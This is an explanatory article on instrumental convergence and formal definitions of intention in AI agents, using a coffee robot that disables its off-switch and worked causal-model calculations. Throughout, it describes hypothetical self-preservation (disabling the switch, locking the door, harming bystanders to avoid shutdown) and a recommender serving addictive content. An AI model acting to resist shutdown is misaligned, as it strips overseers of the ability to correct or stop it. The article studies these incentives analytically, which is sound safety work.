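# Intention, Instrumental Goals and Convergent Subgoals in AI Agents

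## Final goals, subgoals and intentions

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has an off-switch, and a person may press it before the coffee arrives. As Russell (2017) wrote in a set of workshop slides, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even this simple task therefore gives the robot an incentive to disable the switch, although nobody has given it an instinct for survival.

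The coffee robot example illustrates a worry about far more capable machines. Russell's 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, recalls a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener wrote in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire. An off-switch is the simplest way to interfere. If a machine with a slightly wrong purpose also has reason to disable its switch, people lose that remedy in exactly the cases where they need it. The same reasoning can lead to actions beyond disabling the switch. In Russell's lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the robot concludes that it should also Taser the other customers at Starbucks.

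A final goal, by contrast, is what an agent values for its own sake. For the robot, this is the delivered coffee. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use the same robot, whose subgoals include acquiring beans, operating the espresso machine and resisting any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. Each of these matters to the robot only because it helps get the coffee delivered. The same goal can be final for one agent and a subgoal for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake as well as for what it lets them do. A robot may value it only as a means, or not at all.

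### The first statements of convergence

An instrumental goal is convergent if it would serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, robots that make coffee, deliver parcels or sort laundry all need to stay switched on. Getting coffee beans is not a convergent goal, because beans are useful to a robot that makes coffee and to few others.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the claim. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a number of "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He listed self-improvement, protection of the system's utility function (the numerical ranking of outcomes that represents its goals) against modification, self-protection, and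 the acquisition and efficient use of resources. He wrote the paper partly to persuade designers to work against these tendencies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name, the "instrumental convergence thesis", in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. He gives the example of people in modern societies, who have a fairly convergent reason to file their tax returns but would not be said to have a drive to do so.

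In the same paper, Bostrom defends an "orthogonality thesis", on which how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. If that is right, an observer who knows that a machine is very intelligent can infer little about what it ultimately values. The convergence thesis makes some predictions possible. If one machine calculated the decimals of pi and another made paperclips, an observer who knew neither goal could still expect both machines to have a use for more hardware.

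Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that its later popularity has tended to hide. His argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular body or running instance, provided that something with the same goal carries on. Convergent reasons are also not enough to predict which actions an agent will take, since a very capable one may find routes that no human has thought of. Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's formulation moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to many agents to the further claim that many agents will probably pursue them, which needs a separate argument.

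According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), the argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe needs two further premises. Developers must find it hard to be confident, before deploying a system, that they have removed its default tendency to pursue power, and the system must be capable enough for that pursuit to endanger humanity. Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence claim but does not endorse the whole argument, chiefly because he thinks it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

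### Three questions about one outcome

The claim that an AI system "has a goal of self-preservation" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim may be about incentive, meaning whether controlling this outcome would help the agent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) separates whether a variable is useful to control from whether the agent's decision can influence it. It discusses an algorithm that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Controlling the opinions users held before they saw any posts would be useful, but the algorithm cannot influence them. It has an incentive to control the opinions they form afterwards, which are both useful to control and within its influence. Similarly, the coffee robot would benefit if the person never wanted to press the switch, but if it cannot affect the person's mood,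 it can only act on the switch itself.

The claim may instead be about intention, meaning that the outcome is a reason for a particular agent's actual choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have needed to act as it did had the outcome been certain anyway. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants to make them grow and would not bother if they were sure to grow regardless.

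Or the claim may be about convergence, that is, whether agents with most other final goals would have the same reason. Answering this requires considering many possible goals, so studying a single robot cannot settle it. Ward and colleagues' robot intends to acquire beans just as much as it intends to stay on, but only staying on is a plausible candidate for convergence.

A public exchange in 2019 shows what happens when people do not distinguish these concepts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, with a toy decision problem. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has some probability of switching it off, and the agent has a button that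 switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, which Russell called "a simple mathematical observation". The observation is correct for that problem, but it establishes an incentive only for one agent with one goal. It does not establish the broader claim about convergence that Russell had made in an interview LeCun quotes, that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence.

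The replies had flaws too. LeCun answered that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, but this is a prediction about engineers and doesn't address Russell's result. Zador doubted that killing people would be the best plan in most realistic scenarios, since victims might retaliate and less violent ways of staying switched on would work as well. He may well be right, but Russell's result would still hold for the problem as stated. The pseudonymous AI safety researcher TurnTrout wrote in a review of the debate that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and thought that reading it might disorient a newcomer.

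### Which kind of intention

Philosophers use "intention" in several senses. Ward and colleagues formalise the intention *with which* an agent acts, meaning what the action is for, as when a person writes with the intention of finishing a paper. They distinguish this from intentional action, intentions for the future and intentional mental states.

An agent acts intentionally when it does something on purpose. A robot that knocks the off-switch loose while turning round in a narrow kitchen has disabled it, but not intentionally. If the robot unscrews the switch on purpose, the action is intentional, and the intention with which it acts might be to get the coffee delivered or to use the screws elsewhere. An agent can also have an intention for the future without yet acting on it. A person can intend on Monday to buy beans on Friday, and drop the plan on Wednesday. In the technical sense, an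 intentional mental state is any state that is about something, which includes the belief that the kitchen is on the left as well as any plan.

The intention with which an agent acts is the useful notion here because it includes means as well as ends, and so covers instrumental goals. Older formal frameworks in computer science, built around beliefs, desires and intentions, usually treat intention as a primitive, and Ward and colleagues object that these frameworks do not combine easily with statistical learning. They instead define intention in terms of the agent's options, the consequences of each and the value of those consequences. This requires comparatively little of the agent, which need not feel any resolve. It is still debatable whether a given AI system has options and values in the required sense, and many researchers avoid the word "intends" for that reason.

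### The off-switch as a causal model

Making these ideas exact requires a way to write down what an agent can do, what its actions lead to and how much the outcomes are worth. Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), for this, as do Ward and colleagues.

A SCIM has a graph of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are what the agent chooses, and utility variables are numbers whose sum the agent's choices should make as large as possible on average. Every variable except a decision has a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and from its own outside factor, called an exogenous variable. These outside factors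 stand for whatever the model leaves out, and all the chance in the model comes from them. They are independent of one another, and a probability distribution gives the probabilities of their values.

The coffee robot can be modelled as a small SCIM. The robot first chooses whether to disable its off-switch, without knowing whether a person will press it. The person then presses it with probability 0.3. Coffee adds 1 to the robot's utility, and disabling the switch subtracts 0.1.

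| Variable | Kind | What determines its value |
|---|---|---|
| Press | chance | the person presses with probability 0.3 |
| Decision | decision | the robot chooses "disable" or "leave" |
| Switch | chance | broken if the robot disables it, otherwise working |
| Robot | chance | off if the person presses and the switch works, otherwise on |
| Coffee | chance | coffee if the robot is on, otherwise none |
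| Value of the coffee | utility | 1 with coffee, 0 without |
| Cost of disabling | utility | −0.1 if the robot disables the switch, otherwise 0 |

The main chain of arrows runs from the decision to the switch, then to whether the robot is on or off, then to the coffee, and then to the coffee's value. Another arrow runs directly from the decision to the cost. An arrow also runs from the press to whether the robot is on or off, but none runs from the decision to the press, because nothing the robot does here changes the person's mind.

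A setting assigns a value to every outside factor. Only one outside factor matters in this model, and it determines whether the person presses, so there are in effect two settings. The setting and the robot's choice together determine everything else. Expected utility is the average utility across settings, weighted by their probabilities.

| Robot's choice | No press (probability 0.7) | Press (probability 0.3) | Expected utility |
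|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | coffee: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | coffee: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Leave it alone | coffee: 1 | no coffee: 0 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |

Disabling the switch yields an expected utility of 0.9 and leaving it alone yields 0.7, so a robot that maximises expected utility disables the switch, even though the model assigns no value to being on.

The coffee robot disables its switch whenever doing so reduces its utility by less than the probability of a press multiplied by the value of the coffee, here 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Russell claimed in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that his agent would act against the human if the chance of a switch-off were above zero, "however small". That holds because pressing the button doesn't reduce his agent's utility. If disabling the switch reduces the coffee robot's utility by 0.1, the robot does it only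 if the probability of a press is greater than 0.1.

LeCun's safeguards can also be included in the calculation as penalties. A further penalty of more than 0.2 for tampering with the switch would make leaving it alone the better option for the robot. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many such caveats to write each of them into an objective. The model partly supports him, because a penalty for disabling the switch does not stop a robot that can lock the kitchen door instead.

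Suppose the penalty for disabling the switch were 0.4. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 0.7, and disabling it 0.6. The robot would still have an incentive to stay on, since it would gain from a way of doing so that carried no penalty. But it would no longer intend to stay on, because its reason for leaving the switch alone would be to avoid the penalty.

### Policies and interventions

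The robot in this model observes nothing before it chooses, so its choice is a single act. In general, an agent observes something first and follows a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In a SCIM, the arrows into a decision show what the agent observes, and the robot's decision has no such arrows. If the robot could see whether the person was about to press, it would have four policies instead of two: always disable, never disable, disable only when the person is about to press, or disable only when the person is not. The best would be to disable only before a press, with an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Ward and colleagues, like Everitt and colleagues, consider only a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy for a long sequence of actions.

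An intervention changes the model from outside by replacing the function of one or more variables. The simplest kind sets a variable to a fixed value, which is different from observing that value. If the robot has left the switch alone and somebody finds the robot off, the person must have pressed the switch, because nothing else in this model turns the robot off. If somebody instead pulls out the battery, the robot is also off, but the probability that the person pressed the switch is still 0.3, because an intervention affects what is downstream of the variable, not what is upstream.

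Other interventions introduce a new rule. Suppose an engineer adds a hidden second switch, so that the robot shuts down whenever the person tries to turn it off, even if the first switch is disabled. Disabling the first switch now yields 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, while leaving it alone still yields 0.7, so the robot has no reason to disable it. Ward and colleagues use this kind of intervention on a system that recommends videos. The system knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama, and its utility is 1 if the user watches. The user watches anything that fits the preference and also anything addictive. Serving the preference and always showing addictive material both yield 1, so expected utility gives no reason to choose one over the other. If the user is replaced with one who isn't tempted by addictive material, the addictive policy yields 0.

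A SCIM can describe the world as it is or as the agent represents it. Ward and colleagues define intention using the second kind of model, because what an agent intends depends on what it believes. If somebody has secretly cut the wire to a robot's off-switch, the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch. A robot that does not know about the cut wire will still disable the switch, and its reason appears only in its own model, in which the switch still works.

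The running model also assumes that the robot knows exactly what is worth having. Russell's remedy is to drop that assumption. In his lecture, a second robot is unsure of its objective. It reasons that the human will switch it off only if it is doing something wrong, and since it does not want to do anything wrong, it should let the human press the switch. The same numbers lead to this conclusion if the person presses exactly when the coffee would do harm and harmful coffee counts as −1. Disabling the switch then yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) − 0.1 = 0.3, while leaving it alone yields 0.7, because the press stops the robot only when stopping is better. This advantage depends on how well the person judges. If the coffee still does harm with probability 0.3 but the person presses without regard to whether it will, the coffee is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, whether or not the person presses.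 Disabling the switch still yields 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, but leaving it alone yields only 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the robot again does slightly better by disabling the switch.

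## Intention defined by what would change if the outcome were guaranteed

The main formal definitions of intention turn the idea behind the example of Alice and her plants into an exact test. Suppose an outcome would happen even if the agent chose a different action. If that different action would then be at least as good for the agent, the outcome was a reason for the action it took.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) formalizes this test for causal models. It describes an agent by the settings the agent considers possible, the probability it gives to each, and the utility of the resulting world. Ward and colleagues adapted this approach to SCIMs, with changes that matter when an action has uncertain results.

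### Intending to affect a variable

Under the simplest version of the test, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action been unable to affect that outcome. In one of two counterexamples from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a doctor removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else can stop the cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor would not have operated if operating made no difference to whether the patient lived or died, so the test implies that he intended the death, which he did not. He intended to affect the patient's fate, a variable that can take more than one value.

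In the other case, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 50 units of utility if Rufus dies, gains another 50 if Sibella dies, and loses 200 if he goes to jail. If the chance of jail is 5 per cent, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 90. If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack anyway, doing nothing would give Louis only 50, so he would still plant the bomb. The same would be true if Sibella were certain to die. By the simple test, he therefore intends neither death, although he wants both.

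Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of variables. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of the agent's actual action a, and let O′ be a set that includes the variable in question. The agent *intends to affect* that variable if some such set meets two requirements. The set must satisfy

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ as under a)

for the best alternative a′ in a reference set, which is the list of other actions that count as relevant. And no smaller set of variables inside O′ may satisfy the same inequality. The phrase "with O′ as under a" means that in each setting the variables in O′ take the values that a would have given them, while everything else follows from a′. Ward and colleagues call this notion "intention to influence".

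If both deaths were certain, doing nothing would be worth 100 to Louis, which is more than 90. Neither death alone is enough, so the pair is minimal and Louis intends to affect both.

Minimality also excludes side effects. Suppose Louis gained 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's. Guaranteeing Rufus's death would then be enough to make doing nothing worth 100. Guaranteeing Sibella's death as well would not change that value, so Louis does not intend her death.

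*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) restates the requirement so that it compares a set only with smaller sets that also contain the outcome under examination. With that wording, Louis would intend Sibella's death. Guaranteeing her death alone does not remove his reason to plant the bomb, so the smallest set that contains her death and passes the test is the two deaths together. The original wording avoids this result because it also considers the set that contains only Rufus's death.

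### Intending a particular value

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, an agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, considers that value a possible result of its action, and would get at least as much expected utility from it as from any other possible value. The doctor considers both death and a cure possible, and the cure is better, so he intends the cure.

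Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that this definition fits ordinary usage best when the action's result is nearly certain. They find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, though he hopes to, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient whose chance of complete remission is only 30 per cent. They suggest that in such cases it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes, not only the best one, since the ticket buyer might be happy with any prize above $10,000. Ashton similarly objects that an outcome can be good enough to act for without being the best available.

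Ashton also raises a difficulty with guaranteeing the outcome. A plane owner might blow up his own plane to collect the insurance. Testing whether he intends the payout means asking what he would do if the insurer paid anyway. But in the model the insurer pays only after an explosion, so a payout without one can never occur. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign utility to whole worlds, so someone must still decide what that impossible combination is worth.

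A SCIM makes this decision easier because each utility variable depends only on the variables with arrows into it. The value of the coffee depends only on whether there is coffee, so the off-switch model assigns a utility even to the case where the robot stays on after somebody has pressed a working switch. Some difficulty remains because the modeller still has to decide which arrows to draw.

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues extend the 2018 definition to games with several agents. They assume that all the agents know the structure of the game, and expect that relaxing this assumption would allow definitions that depend more on each agent's beliefs.

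### One outcome, several reasons, particular settings

Ward and colleagues build their definition in three steps, starting with a single outcome. An agent intended to cause that outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to collect it. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The law has a separate category, oblique intent, for foreseen side effects such as the loss of the car.

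The one-outcome test has the same trouble with joint reasons that Louis's case showed. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, wants to seem good to her friends and values the tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5. No single benefit would be enough to make her donate, but with all three, donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If the tax deduction were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. The test would therefore not count the deduction as intended, nor, by the same reasoning, either of the other two benefits.

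The remedy is again to look for a minimal set. If any two benefits were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 8, and Alice would no longer donate. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so she intends each of them. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, which she does not care about. She does not intend to receive it, because any set that includes the newsletter works just as well without it. With these numbers, the set of all three benefits isn't minimal, since two are enough. Alice therefore intends each benefit but not the three together as one set, so a list of the outcomes an agent intends should not be read as a single joint intention.

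The last step lets the intended outcome depend on the setting. Suppose a spy in an enemy navy signals to submarines and wants them to sail into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. He intentionally causes them to go east in settings where the mines are in the east, and west where the mines are in the west, so it would be misleading to say simply that he intends them to go east. Now suppose the signal sometimes fails to arrive, and the submarines then choose a direction at random. If they happen to choose the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted, but he did not intentionally cause it, because they would have gone there whatever he had signalled.

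Ward and colleagues exclude such luck by applying minimality to settings as well as to outcomes. If the submarines would hit the mines anyway in some setting, guaranteeing that they hit them there does not make another signal more attractive. That setting can therefore be dropped, so no minimal set of settings contains it.

### The full definition

Ward and colleagues use what they call a *contextual intervention* to guarantee an outcome only in chosen settings. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's function in every setting, while a contextual intervention replaces it only in the chosen ones. For example, an ordinary intervention could keep the coffee robot on whether or not the person presses the switch. A contextual intervention could keep it on if the person presses the switch and change nothing if the person doesn't.

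Under such an intervention, whether the robot is held on depends directly on the outside factor that determines the press, even though that factor belongs to another variable. Expected utility can still be calculated correctly, but some standard results about causal graphs no longer apply to the altered model.

The definition itself is as follows. An agent follows policy π, and REF(π) is a reference set of policies it could have followed instead. O is a set of variables and e is a setting. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of O in e if three conditions hold:

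1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y there is a set of settings. The setting e belongs to the set for every variable in O.
2. For some alternative policy π′ in REF(π), EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y as under π in W), where W is the collection of all these sets of settings.
3. No smaller set of variables inside Y satisfies the inequality, and neither does a smaller set of settings for any variable in Y.

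Under Condition 1, an outcome can be one of several reasons for acting, and different outcomes can matter in different settings. The condition also applies to a particular setting e, so an agent can intend an outcome in one setting but not in another.

The left side of the test in Condition 2 is the expected utility of π, the policy the agent actually follows. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative, π′, when a contextual intervention fixes the variables in Y, in their chosen settings, at the values they would have had under π. If the right side is at least as large, then securing those values explains why the agent prefers π to π′.

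Condition 3 removes whatever is not needed for this. Requiring Y to be minimal excludes the newsletter and Alice's car, and requiring the settings to be minimal excludes the submarines that run into the mines by chance.

Applying the definition directly requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, because the calculation uses the agent's own model. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version based on how the agent's behaviour changes when somebody fixes an outcome.

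### What the coffee robot intends

The coffee robot disables its switch, which yields 0.9. Its only alternative is to leave the switch alone, which yields 0.7. The table shows what that alternative would yield under various guarantees, each of which fixes a variable at the value it has when the robot disables the switch.

| Guarantee | No press (0.7) | Press (0.3) | Expected utility of leaving the switch alone | At least 0.9? |
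|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | no |
| Robot on if nobody presses | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | no |
| Robot on if the person presses | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| Robot on in both settings | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | yes, but not minimal |
| Switch broken if the person presses | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| Coffee if the person presses | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| Cost of 0.1 in both settings | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | no |

If the robot is guaranteed to be on when the person presses, leaving the switch alone yields 1.0, because the robot gets its coffee in both settings and avoids the cost of tampering. Without the guarantee, leaving the switch alone yields only 0.7, so no smaller guarantee would be enough. The robot therefore intentionally causes itself to stay on in the setting where the person presses. By the same calculation, it also intends to break the switch and to get the coffee in that setting. The definition thus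 counts both the goal and each step toward it as intended, although the robot's utility includes only the coffee and the cost.

If nobody presses the switch, the robot stays on whatever it does, and it does not intend this outcome. Guaranteeing that it stays on in both cases would raise the value of leaving the switch alone to 1.0, but guaranteeing it only for the case where someone presses would be enough, so the larger guarantee is not minimal. The robot also does not intend to incur the cost of 0.1, because adding that cost to leaving the switch alone would only make that option worse.

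Minimality can give a stranger result when the model distinguishes between people who might press the switch. Suppose the owner presses with probability 0.25 and a visitor with probability 0.05, and never both. Guaranteeing that the robot survives the owner's press raises the value of leaving the switch alone to 0.95, which is enough. Guaranteeing that it survives the visitor's press raises the value only to 0.75, which is not. Guaranteeing both is not minimal, because the first guarantee is enough alone. So the robot intends to stay on if the owner presses but not if the visitor does, even though the same broken switch saves it in both cases.

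If the penalty for disabling the switch were 0.28 instead of 0.1, disabling it would be worth 0.72. A guarantee against the visitor alone would then be enough to change the robot's choice, so the robot would intend to survive the visitor's press as well. Raising the penalty for tampering would therefore add to what the robot intends. One defence is that when the penalty is small, the threat from the owner already justifies disabling the switch, and the visitor is too small a threat to explain it. But most people would find it odd to describe the two shutdown attempts so differently. This matters little if we only ask whether staying on is among the robot's reasons, since the robot intends it in at least one setting, but it would matter to somebody investigating what happened on the day the visitor pressed the switch.

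### Intended outcomes and actual causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, not what tends to cause events of that kind. One event is an actual cause of another if both happened, the second would not have happened without the first, and the description of the first contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match can be an actual cause of a forest fire, but dropping a match and sneezing cannot, because the sneeze is superfluous. The definition also allows some other variables to be held at their actual values when testing whether the second event would have happened without the first. This matters when a backup would have produced the same outcome if the first event had not happened.

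The proof relies on the minimality of settings. Suppose an agent intends an outcome in some setting, but the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome there. Then guaranteeing the outcome in that setting adds nothing to the value of the alternative, so one could drop the setting and still satisfy the inequality, which contradicts minimality. The alternative must therefore have led to a different outcome, which means the outcome depended on the agent's decision. In the off-switch model, for example, leaving the switch alone would have let a press turn the robot off. As a corollary, an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that every available policy leads to in the agent's own model.

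The definition uses only the agent's own model, so it rules out effects that the agent could not have foreseen. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man drives to his uncle's house to kill him and becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the nephew's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so running over the pedestrian would not kill the uncle. He therefore did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over, even though he had set out to kill him that day.

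A case with a backup cause, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, shows how demanding the theorem is. Jones poisons Smith's drink. If he had not, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith instead. The poisoning is an actual cause of Smith's death because, holding fixed that Black did not persuade Jones, Smith would have lived without the poison. Jones did not know what Black would do, so in his own model Smith's death depended on the poisoning, and he intended the death.

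Suppose instead that Jones had known all about Black and had been certain that Smith would die either way. By the corollary, Jones could not then have intentionally caused the death, although his poison would still have been its actual cause. Many people would say that a man who willingly poisons somebody means to kill him, even if someone else is waiting to do it. The result is defensible only in the narrow sense of intention used here, in which Smith's death cannot explain why Jones chose to poison him rather than wait for Black. If Jones had even a small doubt that Black would succeed, and poisoning Smith was little enough trouble for him, he would intend the death in the settings where Black fails.

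### The recommender whose user falls asleep

Ward and colleagues make two objections to the 2018 notion of intending to bring about a value, one of which is based on the theorem. They argue that under this definition an agent can intend outcomes it cannot influence, and can fail to intend outcomes that are plainly its reason for acting because something better was possible. Their video recommender gains utility when its user watches. They now add that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender high utility even though it cannot make the user fall asleep.

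A numerical example shows both problems. Suppose the user falls asleep with probability 0.1, in which case the app keeps playing, and this is worth 2 to the recommender. A user who stays awake is worth 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't. The recommender shows each user the genre they prefer, comedy or drama, but it could show the other one instead.

- Showing the preferred genre yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.
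- Showing the wrong genre yields 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

Suppose a single variable records whether the user watches, doesn't watch or sleeps with the app on. If this variable were fixed at the values that the preferred genre would lead to, showing the wrong genre would also yield 1.1, so the recommender intends to affect the variable. Its best possible value is sleep, so under the 2018 definition the recommender intends to bring about sleep, even though it cannot influence whether the user sleeps. Under the same definition, it does not intend the user to watch while awake, although that is the only thing its choice of genre achieves.

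Ward and colleagues' definition reverses both results. If watching is guaranteed only when the user is awake, showing the wrong genre already yields 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Guaranteeing it in the settings where the user sleeps as well changes nothing, so the minimality condition excludes those settings. The recommender therefore intends the user to watch when awake and intends nothing about sleep.

Part of the problem comes from combining sleep and watching in one variable. If the model gives sleep its own variable, the recommender does not affect it, and the 2018 definition no longer counts sleep as intended. Someone defending that definition could therefore attribute the problem to the model. But even with separate variables, the 2018 conditions do not depend on the setting. If the recommender intends the app to be running, it intends this every night, whether the user is following the plot or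 has dozed off. A definition has to refer to settings to distinguish between those nights.

The two notions are still closely related. Ward and colleagues show that if an agent intends to influence a variable in the 2018 sense, there is at least one setting in which it intentionally causes that variable's outcome. Their proof starts with a guarantee that covers every setting, then removes settings until no more can be removed. At least one must remain, because otherwise the variable would not have been in the minimal set.

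Attaching intention to settings also replaces the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one. If remission is worth 1 and the operation itself subtracts 0.05, then operating on the patient with a 30 per cent chance of remission yields an expected 0.25, and not operating yields 0. If remission were guaranteed in just those settings where the operation would have worked, not operating would yield 0.3 and become the better choice. The doctor therefore intends remission in those settings and never intends the patient's death.

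However, this definition gives the same result in the lottery example. A buyer who considered the ticket worth its price would intentionally cause the win in the one setting where his number comes up, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought sounded wrong. Ward and colleagues accept this kind of result because they adopt a legal requirement that an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely. If it had to be likely, a person could attempt any number of long-shot crimes without intending any of them. Their choice seems better for assessing AI systems, because a system that desperately tries to avoid shutdown, with a 1 per cent chance of success, still has avoiding shutdown as its reason for acting.

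### Which alternatives to compare

All of these results depend on the reference set. Earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and others compared an action with every other available action, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner made the set adjustable because of cases such as that of Daniel, a philanthropist who can run one of two programmes or do nothing. The first programme would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and the second would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. Daniel chooses the first programme, which has a net value of 8, over the second, which has a net value of 6, and over doing nothing, which is worth 0.

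Compared with all the alternatives at once, Daniel intends to support only schools. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, switching to the other programme would give him 5 schools and 5 clinics, worth 9 after costs, which is more than the 8 he gets from his own programme. Guaranteeing the schools would therefore remove his reason for his choice, while guaranteeing the 4 clinics would not. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both, as intuition suggests, because neither the schools nor the clinics alone would be worth 8.

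The alternatives in the reference set can also determine which intentions the definition identifies. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save only George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of rescuing anyone subtracts 1. He saves George because that is worth 9, while saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes as well, since he would have saved the two men had his shoes been safe. They conclude that a reference set may need to include what society regards as the moral choice.

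They also suggest using the default action, which is often to do nothing or to do what people expect. If the agent takes the default action, the reference set must include another action to compare it with. They acknowledge that people may disagree about the right set, which is another reason a judgement of intention depends on the model. Ward and colleagues keep the reference set in their definition and describe it as the relevant choices available to the agent, but they give no rule for selecting them.

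A test for self-preservation needs at least one alternative that would allow the shutdown to succeed. Suppose the coffee robot has a third option, locking the kitchen door, which keeps everybody away from the switch but lowers its utility by 0.2, to 0.8. Disabling the switch yields 0.9. If an investigator compares disabling the switch only with locking the door, guaranteeing that the robot stays on doesn't change its choice, because it would stay on behind a locked door anyway. It prefers disabling the switch only because that yields 0.1 more. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the robot does not intend to stay on. Adding the option of leaving the switch alone to the reference set reverses that conclusion.

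Whether the reference set can safely include every policy depends on how one reads condition 3. If the inequality has to fail for every smaller set against every policy in the reference set, Daniel's problem returns, because the rival programme prevents the clinics from counting as intended. The natural reading is that conditions 2 and 3 apply to the same single alternative. Daniel then intends to support the clinics relative to doing nothing, and adding more policies to the reference set can never remove this intention. Including every policy does lengthen the list of intentions, and some of them are relative to alternatives that the agent would never have considered seriously.

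### Alternatives that were already as good

If an alternative policy is at least as good as the actual one even when no outcome is guaranteed, the inequality already holds. The minimal set of guaranteed outcomes is then empty, so the agent intends nothing relative to that alternative.

In the original recommender example, where no user falls asleep, showing addictive material and serving the user's preference both yield 1, so a recommender that chooses addictive material intends nothing relative to serving the preference. Yet Ward and colleagues state that it intentionally causes the user to watch. This can be true only relative to a worse policy, such as showing the wrong genre, which yields 0 but would yield 1 if watching were guaranteed. Their claim is therefore correct when condition 3 is applied to one alternative at a time. If every policy had to be considered at once, as in the 2018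 definition with a full reference set, the recommender would not intend to make the user watch, because serving the preference is equally good.

Arguably, the recommender intends nothing relative to the equally good policy. Its utility gives it a reason to choose either policy over showing the wrong genre, but no reason to choose addictive material over what the user likes. The only explanation for its choice between the two is how it breaks ties.

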